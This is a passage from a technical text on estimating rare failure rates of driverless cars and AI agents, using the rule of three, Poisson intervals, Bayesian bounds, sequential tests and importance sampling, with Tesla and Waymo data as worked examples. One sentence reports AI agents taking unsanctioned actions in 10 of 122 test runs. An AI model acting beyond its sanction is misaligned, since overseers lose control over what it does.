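The remedy is to count how often the agent meets a condition and how often it fails there. If it meets condition $c$ on $M_c$ occasions and fails on $F_c$ of them, the per-encounter failure rate is

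$$q_c=\frac{F_c}{M_c}.$$

If the agent has $e_c$ such encounters per million miles, the condition contributes $e_cq_c$ failures per million miles to the fleet average. Separating the two factors is useful because $e_c$ depends mostly on where and when the fleet drives, while $q_c$ depends mostly on how well the agent handles the condition.

Suppose a fleet meets one stopped school bus every 2,000 miles and illegally passes one in 500 of them. That is one illegal pass per million miles. If the company moves the cars to a suburb where they meet a stopped bus every 200 miles, the rate per mile rises tenfold, and in the summer holidays it falls to almost zero. The cars still illegally pass one in 500 of the stopped buses they meet, and only a change in that figure would show that the software had got better or worse.

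For a software agent, the encounters might be requests to delete data or tool calls that time out. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, about 8%, under unusual test settings. That rate is specific to those settings and cannot be read as a rate in ordinary use, because the result does not include how often ordinary users create them.

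Per-encounter rates take more work to collect than per-mile rates. A company can read mileage off an odometer, but it has to log every stopped bus to count encounters, including the thousands that its cars handled without trouble. It also needs a rule for what counts as an encounter. A bus on the far side of a wide road may or may not count, and a car that follows one bus through six stops could be recorded as having one encounter or six.

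A harder problem is that the agent's own sensors usually produce the log. If the software mistakes a school bus for a lorry and drives past, the log may show neither the encounter nor the failure, so the worst errors are missing from both counts. An independent record avoids this. In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded the violations. The district could in principle count the encounters too, by matching the times and places of its bus stops against Waymo's location data, but the two sides would have to share their records.

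The company also has to choose its categories before it sees the failures, because otherwise it can get almost any failure rate it likes. Suppose a car wrongly passes a stopped bus on a hill, in low sun, with a van in the next lane. That might be one failure in 5,000 encounters with stopped buses, but one in three if you count only those with a hill, low sun and a van alongside. A company could use the broad category to play the failure down, and a critic could use the narrow one to make it sound routine.

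A list of conditions made in advance will omit some that later turn out to matter, as a shortage of remote assistants did in San Francisco. The company can add a category later, but it should estimate the failure rate only from encounters after the category was added, or from a search of its old logs for every similar encounter. Otherwise, the failure that prompted the new category would make the estimated rate too high.

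Finally, each category holds little data. Splitting encounters with stopped school buses by five cities, by light and dark, and by wet and dry gives 20 categories. Most will have few encounters and no failures, and it can take a very large number of encounters without a failure to show that the failure rate is low. Software updates shrink the data further. One release introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, and the company issued a fix about two months after deploying that release widely, so encounters from the previous spring were no evidence about the cars on the road in October. Having many categories also produces false alarms. If an agent performs equally well in 100 categories and the company investigates any result that chance would produce only 5% of the time, it should expect about five false alarms.

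## Statistical bounds from operating experience

An agent may have no recorded failures in a rare condition because it handles the condition well, or because it has hardly ever encountered it. To tell these apart, analysts calculate the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the record. For rare conditions, this rate is usually uncomfortably high.

### The rule of three

Under the Poisson model, an agent with failure rate $\lambda$ gets through an exposure $T$ without failing with probability $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for the rate gives

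$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{T}=\frac{2.996}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}.$$

If an agent operates for a time or distance $T$ without a failure, $3/T$ is a 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate, because an agent with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a record. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. A million miles without a failure gives a bound of three failures per million miles. For $n$ separate trials without a failure, the bound is about $3/n$, so 1,000 failure-free tasks give a bound of three failures per thousand tasks.

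Choosing a different confidence level changes only the numerator of the bound, which is 0.7 for 50% confidence, 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. A 95% confidence level means that the method gives too low a bound at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below the bound may differ from 95%, because it also depends on what was known about the agent beforehand.

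The rule assumes that somebody notices every failure. If a supervisor or grader catches only a share $s$ of them, the bound rises to $3/(sT)$. With a grader that catches 60%, a million miles with no detected failures give a bound of five failures per million miles instead of three.

Tesla's robotaxis show that a clean record can be strong evidence about one kind of failure and almost none about another. In January 2026 Tesla began removing the safety monitors, employees who rode in the cars to step in if needed. Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* that Tesla's head of AI claimed in July more than 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents". The upper bound is 7.9 notable incidents per million miles. Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so even if "notable" meant "causing an injury",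 the record was too short to show that the cars were safer than people. "Notable" must also exclude several crashes, because federal files list three driverless Tesla crashes in May and three in June, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company.

Tesla's driverless fleet had covered 3.1 million miles by 18 October. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* gives Tesla's counts of three kinds of event, all zero, and the company's estimates for human drivers over the same distance. The upper bound on the rate of each kind of event is just under one per million miles.

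| Event | Tesla's count | Expected from human drivers | Chance of a zero count at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with an injury | 0 | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Collision with an airbag deployment | 0 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 0.52 | 59% |

If Tesla's estimates for human drivers are fair, the zeros for injuries and airbag deployments are good evidence that its cars do better. The zero for pedestrians and cyclists is hardly evidence, since cars no better than human drivers would probably have had the same result.

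Tesla counts an injury only when the robotaxi made the first contact. It therefore left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone in the SUV went to hospital. Waymo counts injury crashes whoever was at fault, so the two companies' figures are not comparable. Only 113,000 of Tesla's miles were in rain. Zero injuries over that distance give an upper bound of 27 injuries per million miles, nine times Tesla's estimate of the average human rate.

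### Bounds after one or more failures

The same reasoning works for any number of failures. For $k$ failures, the upper limit $U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit $L$ is the rate at which $k$ or more would have only a 2.5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{(UT)^i}{i!}e^{-UT}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=k}^{\infty}\frac{(LT)^i}{i!}e^{-LT}=0.025.$$

The range from $L$ to $U$ is the exact 95% interval. It uses Poisson probabilities directly because a bell-curve approximation works badly for small counts.

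Jacobs writes in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that Tesla reported nine robotaxi crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or about 18 per million miles. For $k=9$, the equations give $LT=4.1$ and $UT=17.1$, so the interval runs from about 8 to 34 crashes per million miles.

The interval accounts for chance but not for an error in the mileage. DonanımHaber's *Tesla'nın robotaksileri insan sürücülerden daha fazla kaza yapıyor olabilir* traces the mileage to a chart in Tesla's financial report. The rate would be 22.5 per million miles if the cars had driven 400,000 miles, and 15 if they had driven 600,000. The cars also had safety monitors aboard, so the rate describes the car and the monitor together and would presumably have been higher without the monitors.

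Jacobs puts the crash rate of human drivers at two police-reported crashes per million miles, or five after allowing for unreported ones. Tesla's whole interval lies above both figures, but its nine crashes may include contacts that no human driver would report. If the insurance institute's 22% for driverless-car crashes in general applied to Tesla, only about two of the nine would count. Tesla's rate would then be four per million miles, with an interval from 0.5 to 14, so its cars could be better or worse than human drivers. Outsiders could not tell which crashes should count because Tesla had redacted every crash description, as Electrek complained.

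Later figures give narrower intervals. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* covers the filings up to January 2026, and Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* estimates the mileage. Motorhead counted the driverless crashes up to September.

| Period | Crashes | Approximate miles | Crashes per million miles | Exact 95% interval |
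|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to November 2025, monitors aboard | 9 | 500,000 | 18 | 8 to 34 |
| Launch to January 2026, monitors aboard | 14 | 800,000 | 17.5 | 10 to 29 |
| Driverless, to September 2026 | 24 | 2 million | 12 | 8 to 18 |

Motorhead argues that crashes have risen faster than mileage, pointing to nine driverless crashes in August and six in September, but Tesla's mileage claims suggest otherwise. If the 380,000 miles announced in July were those driven through the end of June, the driverless cars had about 16 crashes per million miles by then and 11 per million over the next three months. The earlier rate is based on only six crashes, so the drop is not good evidence of an improvement either.

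Across all 43 robotaxi reports, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months*. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles in December 2026, but Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. Until Tesla clarifies this, the figure can't be used as the denominator of a driverless crash rate.

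A safety claim needs only the upper limit on the failure rate. Putting the whole 5% error probability on that side gives a bound of $4.7/T$ after one failure, $6.3/T$ after two and $7.8/T$ after three.

### Kalra and Paddock's estimates

In 2016, when Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, two researchers at the RAND Corporation worked out how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started with the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and asked how many miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's rate was no higher. They treated each mile as a trial, with a chance $F$ of failure:

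$$n=\frac{\ln(1-0.95)}{\ln(1-F)}=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million miles}.$$

The rule of three also gives 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by $1.09\times10^{-8}$. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Kalra and Paddock then allowed for failures. To estimate a rate to within 20%, a fleet needs about $(1.96/0.2)^2=96$ failures, where 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of a 95% interval. At the human death rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Finally they asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was safer than human drivers, if its true rate $\lambda_1$ was 20% below the human rate $\lambda_0$. The answer is

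$$n=\lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2,$$

where 1.645 limits the chance of a false claim of superiority to 5% and 0.842 gives the fleet an 80% chance of demonstrating a real one. For deaths this comes to 11 billion miles.

| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
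| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by driving them before putting them on sale. They treated a fleet of 100 cars as larger than any in existence. Waymo now runs more than 4,000 cars and had logged 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. It adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, it would have passed 275 million miles in early July and would reach about 370 million by the end of the year.

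That does not settle the question about deaths, because the 275 million figure applies only if there were none in those miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately. We can still bound the fatal crash rate using Waymo's three crashes with a serious injury or death. If none was fatal, the 95% upper bound is 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and if all three were, it is 2.9. Even the lower figure is just above the benchmark.

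The benchmark is a poor match for a city taxi service because it includes motorways, motorcycles and heavy lorries. It also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock point out that the US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and that uncertainty about the human rate would further increase the mileage needed.

Waymo has driven much farther than any of the distances in the table for injuries, so its advantage on injuries is convincing despite disputes over the benchmark. It would need more than 40 years at its present pace to reach the 8.8 billion miles for deaths.

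### The bound in a rare condition

The example fleet drives 0.1% of its miles in its rare condition. To show fewer than one failure per million miles there, it must drive three million miles in that condition without a failure, which requires three billion miles in total. Waymo would need 15 years to drive that far at its present pace. A fleet with 271.3 million total miles would have only 271,300 in the rare condition. If it had no failures in those miles, the upper bound on its failure rate there would be 11 per million miles.

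Discovering a serious danger takes far less driving than ruling one out. The example agent fails 200 times per million miles in the rare condition, so it has a 95% chance of failing there at least once within 15,000 such miles. The fleet accumulates those miles after driving 15 million miles in total, which is 1/200 of the distance it would need to show that the condition is safe. But somebody has to record the failure under the right condition, or it will count only toward the average failure rate.

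Testing many conditions raises the requirement again. If a developer wants the bounds for 100 conditions to all hold together with 95% confidence, each bound needs 99.95% confidence, which replaces the 3 with 7.6.

Software agents can accumulate exposure faster than cars, but the same calculation applies. If one task in 1,000 involves deleting data, showing that fewer than one deletion in 10,000 goes wrong requires 30,000 deletions that someone has checked and found correct, and therefore 30 million tasks.

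### The limit arguments of 1993

Engineers had already faced this problem with the software that flies airliners. Aviation authorities expect the most critical functions to fail less than about once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no test could confirm such a rate. By the rule of three, confirming it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously.

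They also ruled out two apparent shortcuts. One was to track how the failure rate falls as engineers fix faults and extrapolate the curve. At these rates, the remaining faults take so long to appear that there is no data for the part of the curve that matters. The other was to run several separately written programs and take a majority vote. If three programs fail independently, the chance that they all fail together is tiny. But experiments had found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs, and measuring how often that happens at very low rates takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

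Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose that before any testing every failure rate seems equally plausible. After an exposure $T$ with no failures, Bayes' rule gives the rate the probability density $Te^{-\lambda T}$. The chance of no failures over a further exposure $u$ is then

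$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda u}\,Te^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda=\frac{T}{T+u}.$$

For $u=T$ this is one half, so a car that has driven a million miles without a failure has only an even chance of driving the next million without one, and a 9% chance of driving another ten million. Only strong prior grounds for confidence can justify a much longer forecast. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that design reviews, good working practices or mathematical proofs could supply such grounds at the level aviation required, and thought it wiser to avoid designs whose safety depended on such claims.

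Reliability is easier to measure for driving than for aviation. At 25 mph, human driving causes about one death per 3.7 million hours, a rate some 270 times higher than the aviation target. A large fleet can therefore come close to measuring its average death rate. A condition that makes up a thousandth of the driving supplies only a thousandth of the hours, so the death rate in that condition is still hard to measure.

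### Conservative Bayesian inference

If the operating record is too short, a developer has to combine it with other evidence. The usual Bayesian method starts with a prior, a full probability distribution over possible failure rates, set before seeing the record. Few people can honestly give one, and its shape can determine the result. Peter Bishop, Strigini and other researchers developed a more cautious method. It requires only one or two modest statements of belief, and then uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied it to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

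Suppose an assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most some very low value $\varepsilon$, and the developer wants to claim that it is at most a larger value $p$. The fleet then drives $n$ miles without a failure. An agent with rate $\lambda$ does this with probability $e^{-\lambda n}$, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\lambda\le p\mid\text{no failures})=\frac{A}{A+B},$$

where $A$ is the average of $e^{-\lambda n}$ over the part of the prior at or below $p$, and $B$ is the average over the part above $p$, each weighted by its prior probability. The least favourable prior makes $A$ as small and $B$ as large as possible. It can be found in two steps:

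1. A share $\theta$ of the probability must lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. A clean record is least likely there at $\varepsilon$ itself, so putting the whole share at $\varepsilon$ makes its contribution to $A$ as small as possible, $\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}$.
2. The remaining $1-\theta$ could lie anywhere above $\varepsilon$. Any of it at or below $p$ would support the claim, so the worst prior puts it all above $p$. A clean record is most likely just above $p$, which gives $B$ its largest value, $(1-\theta)e^{-pn}$.

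The assessor's confidence after the test is therefore at least

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

Suppose $\theta=0.9$, $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$, $p=10^{-6}$ and $n$ is one million miles. The numerator is $0.9\times e^{-0.1}=0.814$, and the additional term in the denominator is $0.1\times e^{-1}=0.037$. The result is $0.814/0.851$, or about 96%. By the rule of three, reaching 95% confidence from the driving alone would take three million miles, and that confidence is a property of the method, not a probability about this agent.

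The result depends heavily on $\theta$ when the record is short.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most $10^{-7}$ | After 1 million clean miles | After 3 million | After 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 62% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 71% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The percentages are the minimum confidence that the rate is at most $10^{-6}$. No amount of failure-free driving raises the guaranteed confidence that the rate is at most $10^{-7}$, because the worst-case prior can put the remaining probability on rates just above $10^{-7}$, which would produce almost the same record.

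An assessor might draw $\theta$ from simulation, closed-track tests, a review of the safety design, or the record of an earlier version. The developer's record of similar claims could also help. If the developer has made ten such claims about past releases and later experience confirmed nine, there is some basis for setting $\theta$ at 90%. Reading a learned agent's code contributes little, but it may be possible to prove that a simple hand-written program correctly limits what the agent can do.

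An obvious objection is that the result depends mostly on $\theta$. The assessor in the example was already 90% confident, and a million miles of driving added only six percentage points. That 90% also applied to a failure rate ten times lower than the one the developer wanted to claim. Reaching 90% confidence in that lower rate from driving alone would take 23 million miles without a failure. If $\theta$ is based on a simulator that nobody has checked, the 96% is no more trustworthy than the simulator.

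I think the objection is right about the example but not fatal to the method.

A regulator can solve the formula for the $\theta$ that the claim requires. For 95% confidence after a million failure-free miles, $\theta$ must be about 89%, and the developer then has to defend that number openly. A conventional prior would leave the same assumption implicit in the shape of its distribution.

The method also guarantees no confidence once a failure happens, because the worst prior puts the favourable probability at a failure rate of zero, and an agent with that rate could never have failed. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no real car's failure rate can be below some floor. The confidence then depends as much on the floor as on $\theta$. In the example with one failure in the million miles, a floor of one failure per 100 million miles gives a confidence of about 20%, and a floor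 of one per billion gives about 2%.

### Clustered failures

Clustered failures make all these bounds too low. If each shared cause produces $m$ failures on average, a failure-free record gives an upper bound of $3/T$ on the rate of causes, and so $3m/T$ on the rate of failures. For example, if a power cut strands 20 cars on average, a million miles without a stranded car gives a bound of 60 stranded cars per million miles instead of three.

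When the count is not zero, analysts can widen the interval to allow for overdispersion, as in the reanalysis of California's disengagements. If the ratio of observed to predicted scatter were 2, the interval for Tesla's nine crashes would widen to roughly 7 to 45 per million miles. Nobody has published the ratio for Tesla, and analysts cannot estimate one from a record with no failures, because there is no scatter to measure. In that case, the developer has to take $m$ from similar systems or from an analysis of what could make many units fail together.

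### Software updates

An update can change how the agent behaves, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed, so the strictest rule counts only the miles driven on the current version. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter and gets new software every month drives about 17 million miles on each version. If there are no failures in those miles, the bound is 0.18 failures per million miles. In a condition that makes up 0.1% of driving, the bound is 180 per million, nearly as high as the dangerous rate in the example fleet.

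Throwing away all the old evidence is usually too strict, since most updates leave most behaviour alone. A common compromise counts each old mile as a fraction $w$ of a new one:

$$T_{\text{eff}}=T_{\text{new}}+w\,T_{\text{old}}.$$

The analyst weights old failures by the same fraction, $w$. With 10 million failure-free miles on the new version, 90 million on the old one and $w=0.2$, the effective exposure is 28 million miles and the bound is 0.11 failures per million miles. Ignoring the old miles would give 0.30, and counting them in full would give 0.03. Choosing $w$ is difficult. Running the new version on logged scenes from the old one can show how often the two behave differently, but the difference may be small overall and still be large around school buses.

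Another approach is to state the assumption as a probability. If the assessor is 96% confident that the old version met the target and 95% confident that the new version is no worse, then confidence in the new version is at least $0.96+0.95-1$, or 91%. Each further update lowers this bound by a few more percentage points unless evidence from new driving raises it again. Littlewood, Strigini and others have studied such arguments in more detail.

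### Stopping when the numbers look good

The rule of three also assumes that the developer did not choose the stretch of driving because it was clean. Suppose an agent fails exactly once per million miles, and its developer waits for any run of three million miles without a failure before announcing that the rate is below one per million. Such a run is certain to come eventually. The average wait is

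$$\frac{e^{\lambda a}-1}{\lambda}\approx 19\text{ million miles},$$

with $\lambda=1$ per million miles and a run of $a=3$ million. A fleet of Waymo's size drives that far in about five weeks.

Sequential tests let a developer check the results at any time without this problem. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard one in the 1940s. It compares an unacceptable rate $\lambda_0$ with a good rate $\lambda_1$ by calculating how much better the good rate explains the whole record so far, $k$ failures in exposure $T$:

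$$R=\left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0}\right)^k e^{(\lambda_0-\lambda_1)T}.$$

An agent whose true rate is $\lambda_0$ or worse has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $R=20$, however often the developer looks. With $\lambda_0=1$ and $\lambda_1=0.2$ per million miles, the agent passes at

$$T=3.7+2.0k\text{ million miles}.$$

A system with no failures passes after 3.7 million miles instead of 3 million, and each failure adds another 2 million. The extra mileage is modest for a test that can be stopped at any point. The test must still count every mile from the start, including those before a failure.

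### Planned assurance tests

Alternatively, the developer can decide before the test begins how long it will be and how many failures it will allow. A test that allows no failures is the shortest, but many good agents fail it. An agent that averages one failure per million miles would pass each test in the table only 5% of the time.

| Failures allowed | Miles needed | Chance that an agent with 0.2 failures per million miles passes |
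|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 55% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 75% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 87% |
| 5 | 10.5 million | 98% |

*Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) looks for test plans that balance two risks. The consumer's risk is the probability that an agent that passes is unacceptable, and the producer's risk is the probability that an agent that fails is good. The paper estimates both from Waymo's disengagements between 2017 and 2019, taking 0.016 disengagements per car per day as the highest acceptable rate and 0.013 as clearly good. With the consumer's risk held to 8.6%, a plan that allowed no disengagements had about a 25% chance of a pass and a producer's risk of 31%. A plan with 1,302 car-days and up to 21 disengagements had a 76% chance of a pass and a producer's risk of 10%.

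That plan relies more on the earlier data than its 8.6% suggests. A car at the highest acceptable rate would have about 20.8 disengagements in 1,302 days and would pass the test 57% of the time. The consumer's risk is low mainly because Waymo's past record made such a high rate unlikely. If the new software were worse than the old, the test would offer little protection. To lower that 57% to 5%, the test could allow no more than 13 disengagements, and a car at the good rate would then pass only about 20% of the time. The two rates are too close for a test of that length to separate them without the prior.

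Showing that a fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers takes far fewer miles when the difference is large. Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles apply to a fleet 20% safer than human drivers. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% lower, it would have an 87% chance of showing that it was better than the human rate in a test of 578 million miles that allowed up to two fatal crashes. Waymo could drive that far in just under three years, though its software would change many times in that period. For a rate of one failure per million miles in the example fleet's rare condition, the corresponding test would take 6.3 billion fleet miles, or more than 30 years.

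## Estimating rare failures with targeted tests and tail models

Most of the billions of miles in these calculations are ordinary driving, which provides no evidence about the rare condition. A developer who can create that condition on a test track or in a simulator can skip the ordinary driving. This reduces the required distance for the example fleet's rare condition from three billion miles to three million. The developer then has to convert the results of an unnaturally hard test into a failure rate for normal use.

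### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is the standard way to make this conversion. The tester runs a dangerous condition more often than it occurs in use, and multiplies each result by a weight:

$$\text{weight}=\frac{\text{natural frequency}}{\text{test frequency}}.$$

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in normal use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the agent fails in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. The true failure probability $\mu$ is then

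$$\mu=\sum_x p(x)f(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x).$$

The right-hand side is the average weighted result in the test, so the tester can estimate $\mu$ from $n$ test runs as

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}f(x_i).$$

This works only if $q(x)$ is above zero for every situation in which the agent can fail.

Suppose a condition occurs once in 10,000 runs and makes the agent fail in 1% of them, and the agent never fails otherwise. The failure probability is one in a million, so it would take about 100 million natural runs to see 100 failures. A tester who puts the condition into half of 20,000 runs will also see about 100. Each has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$, and the estimate is

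$$\frac{100\times0.0002}{20{,}000}=10^{-6}.$$

A count of 100 failures typically varies by about 10, so both estimates have a relative standard error of about 10%. The targeted test reaches this precision with 1/5,000 as many runs.

The test cannot measure how often the condition occurs in use. If it occurs once in 5,000 runs instead of the assumed once in 10,000, the true failure probability is twice the estimate. The versions of the condition in the test must also resemble those in use. If the condition is fog and the tester stages only the thickest fog, the measured failure rate of 1% will be too high.

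Engineers have long used a related method, accelerated testing, on physical products. They might run a component hot for a month and use a known law of chemistry to work out how long it would last at room temperature. Pan and colleagues describe three forms for AI systems: speeding up use, corrupting the inputs, and making the environment harsher. If speeding up use leaves each run the same, the failure rate per run needs no conversion. For the other two forms, no general law converts the test failure rate into the normal one, such as when an agent is tested with ten times the usual number of corrupted inputs. Testers who know how often each kind of corruption occurs in use can convert the rate with importance weights.

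### Failures outside the sampled condition

Suppose the agent has another weakness that nobody has thought of. A different condition also occurs once in 10,000 runs, and the agent fails in 10% of those runs. The true failure probability is then 11 in a million.

The test includes this condition only by accident, in about one of its 10,000 ordinary runs, and there is a 90% chance that the condition causes no failure in that run. If it causes none, the tester reports a failure rate of one in a million, give or take 10%, when the true rate is 11 times that. The margin of error doesn't reflect this mistake because the tester calculates it from the failures that occurred.

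In the remaining 10% of cases, an ordinary run fails. That run has a weight of about 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of the other failures, and it raises the estimate to about 101 in a million. Over many repetitions, the estimates would average 11 in a million, so the method is statistically unbiased. But a single estimate would usually be far too low and occasionally far too high. If the simulator cannot produce the unknown condition, the average will also be wrong.

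By the rule of three, 10,000 ordinary runs without a failure give an upper bound of 300 failures per million. The full result is therefore one failure per million from the known condition, plus up to about 300 per million from everything else.

### Adaptive search

A tester can use early failures to find dangerous conditions instead of choosing them by hand. In the cross-entropy method, the tester draws situations at random, identifies what the failures have in common, and draws more situations of that kind. After several rounds, the tester uses the resulting test distribution for importance sampling.

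Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tried this on three small language models using school maths problems. Changing the names and numbers in each problem gave about 100,000 versions. Each model answered each version several times, and the version counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong.

The failures were highly concentrated. On a problem about juggling, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. With failures that concentrated, the search needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than random testing, but only 3.7 times fewer for a model whose failures were more scattered.

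The search can't improve until it finds a failure. If the true failure rate is one in 100,000 and each round has 1,000 runs, about 99 rounds in 100 will contain no failures and leave the search unchanged. Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and problem with too few failures to measure. The failure rates they estimated precisely were mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%, well above the 0.001% that "five nines" implies.

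The test also included situations sampled at their natural frequency, a precaution known as defensive sampling. This stops any weight from becoming very large, but conditions that are rare in use remain rare in that part of the test.

### Splitting

Splitting can reach much rarer failures, provided that the tester can measure how close each run came to failing. For a car, the measure might be its smallest distance from a pedestrian. Let $s$ be a score that rises as the run gets closer to failure, and choose levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K$, with failure at $L_K$. Then

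$$P(s\ge L_K)=P(s\ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}P(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}).$$

The tester simulates 1,000 runs, keeps the 100 that came closest to failure, and makes random variations of them until there are 1,000 runs at least that close. Repeating this splits a very rare failure into a series of levels, each fairly likely to be reached from the one before. If one run in ten passes each of six levels, the failure probability is one in a million, and the tester has simulated about 6,000 runs. The relative error would be about 23% if the runs at each level were independent, and direct simulation would need about 18 million runs for the same precision. In practice the variations resemble the runs they came from, so the error is larger.

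Splitting works badly when failures come without warning. A car may pass close to pedestrians it detects without ever hitting one, while the main danger is the occasional pedestrian it does not detect at all. Splitting would concentrate on the close passes. For a software agent that deletes a database with a single command, there may be no intermediate stage to measure.

### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

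Much safety testing searches for failures without estimating how often they occur. Driving researchers call this falsification, and language model developers call it red teaming. If a search tries 10,000 traffic scenes and finds 50 crashes, the 0.5% measures how well the search finds crashes. To turn this into a crash rate, the tester must know how often each scene occurs in traffic and how often the search would select it.

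A single failure can justify a repair, so finding failures is useful even without knowing how often they occur. But a developer cannot compare two agents by how many failures a search found, because the search may have been better at finding one agent's failures than the other's. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats estimation and exploration as separate stages.

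According to *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), which proposes its own search method for driverless cars, falsification often relies on a few hand-picked variables and works poorly with many vehicles at once. Rare-event simulation often uses simplified traffic models, which make it less realistic.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tried to use one method both to find extreme answers and to estimate their probability. They generated random prompts from a formula and used splitting to find those that produced extremely long or repetitive answers. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to a model's internals, so they could use it on commercial models such as GPT-5.4. The resulting probabilities apply to the artificial prompts, which are strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) chosen by the formula. Eshra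 and colleagues describe these probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

### Trained traffic for testing driverless cars

Traffic is hard to sample by hand because any nearby vehicle can do something dangerous at any moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose when those vehicles do so.

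They began with a simulator in which the surrounding cars behaved like human drivers in recorded traffic. The network could change the probability that a selected car would make a dangerous manoeuvre at a selected moment, while the other cars drove normally. Because the researchers knew both the natural and the altered probabilities, they could weight each crash to correct for the change.

The network learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because nearly all driving is uneventful, so the rare informative moments had little effect on training. Feng and colleagues used a method they call dense reinforcement learning, which deletes the uneventful moments and joins the dangerous ones together. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

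For estimating a crash rate, however, causing as many crashes as possible is the wrong goal. A few crashes with enormous weights can dominate the estimate and make it unstable. The reward for a simulated drive $x$ was therefore

$$r(x)=-I(x)\,W_\pi(x)\,W_b(x),$$

where $I(x)$ is 1 if there was a crash and 0 otherwise. $W_\pi$ is the crash's weight under the traffic being trained, and $W_b$ is its weight under the fixed traffic that supplied the training data. Maximising this reward makes the variance of the estimate as small as possible. When the researchers instead collected data with the traffic they were training, the result underestimated the crash rate.

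Their basic experiment used 400-metre drives on a two-lane motorway.

| | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million drives | 0.158 | 3,210 |
| Drives needed for the same precision | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Approximate crashes in those drives | 30 | 290 |

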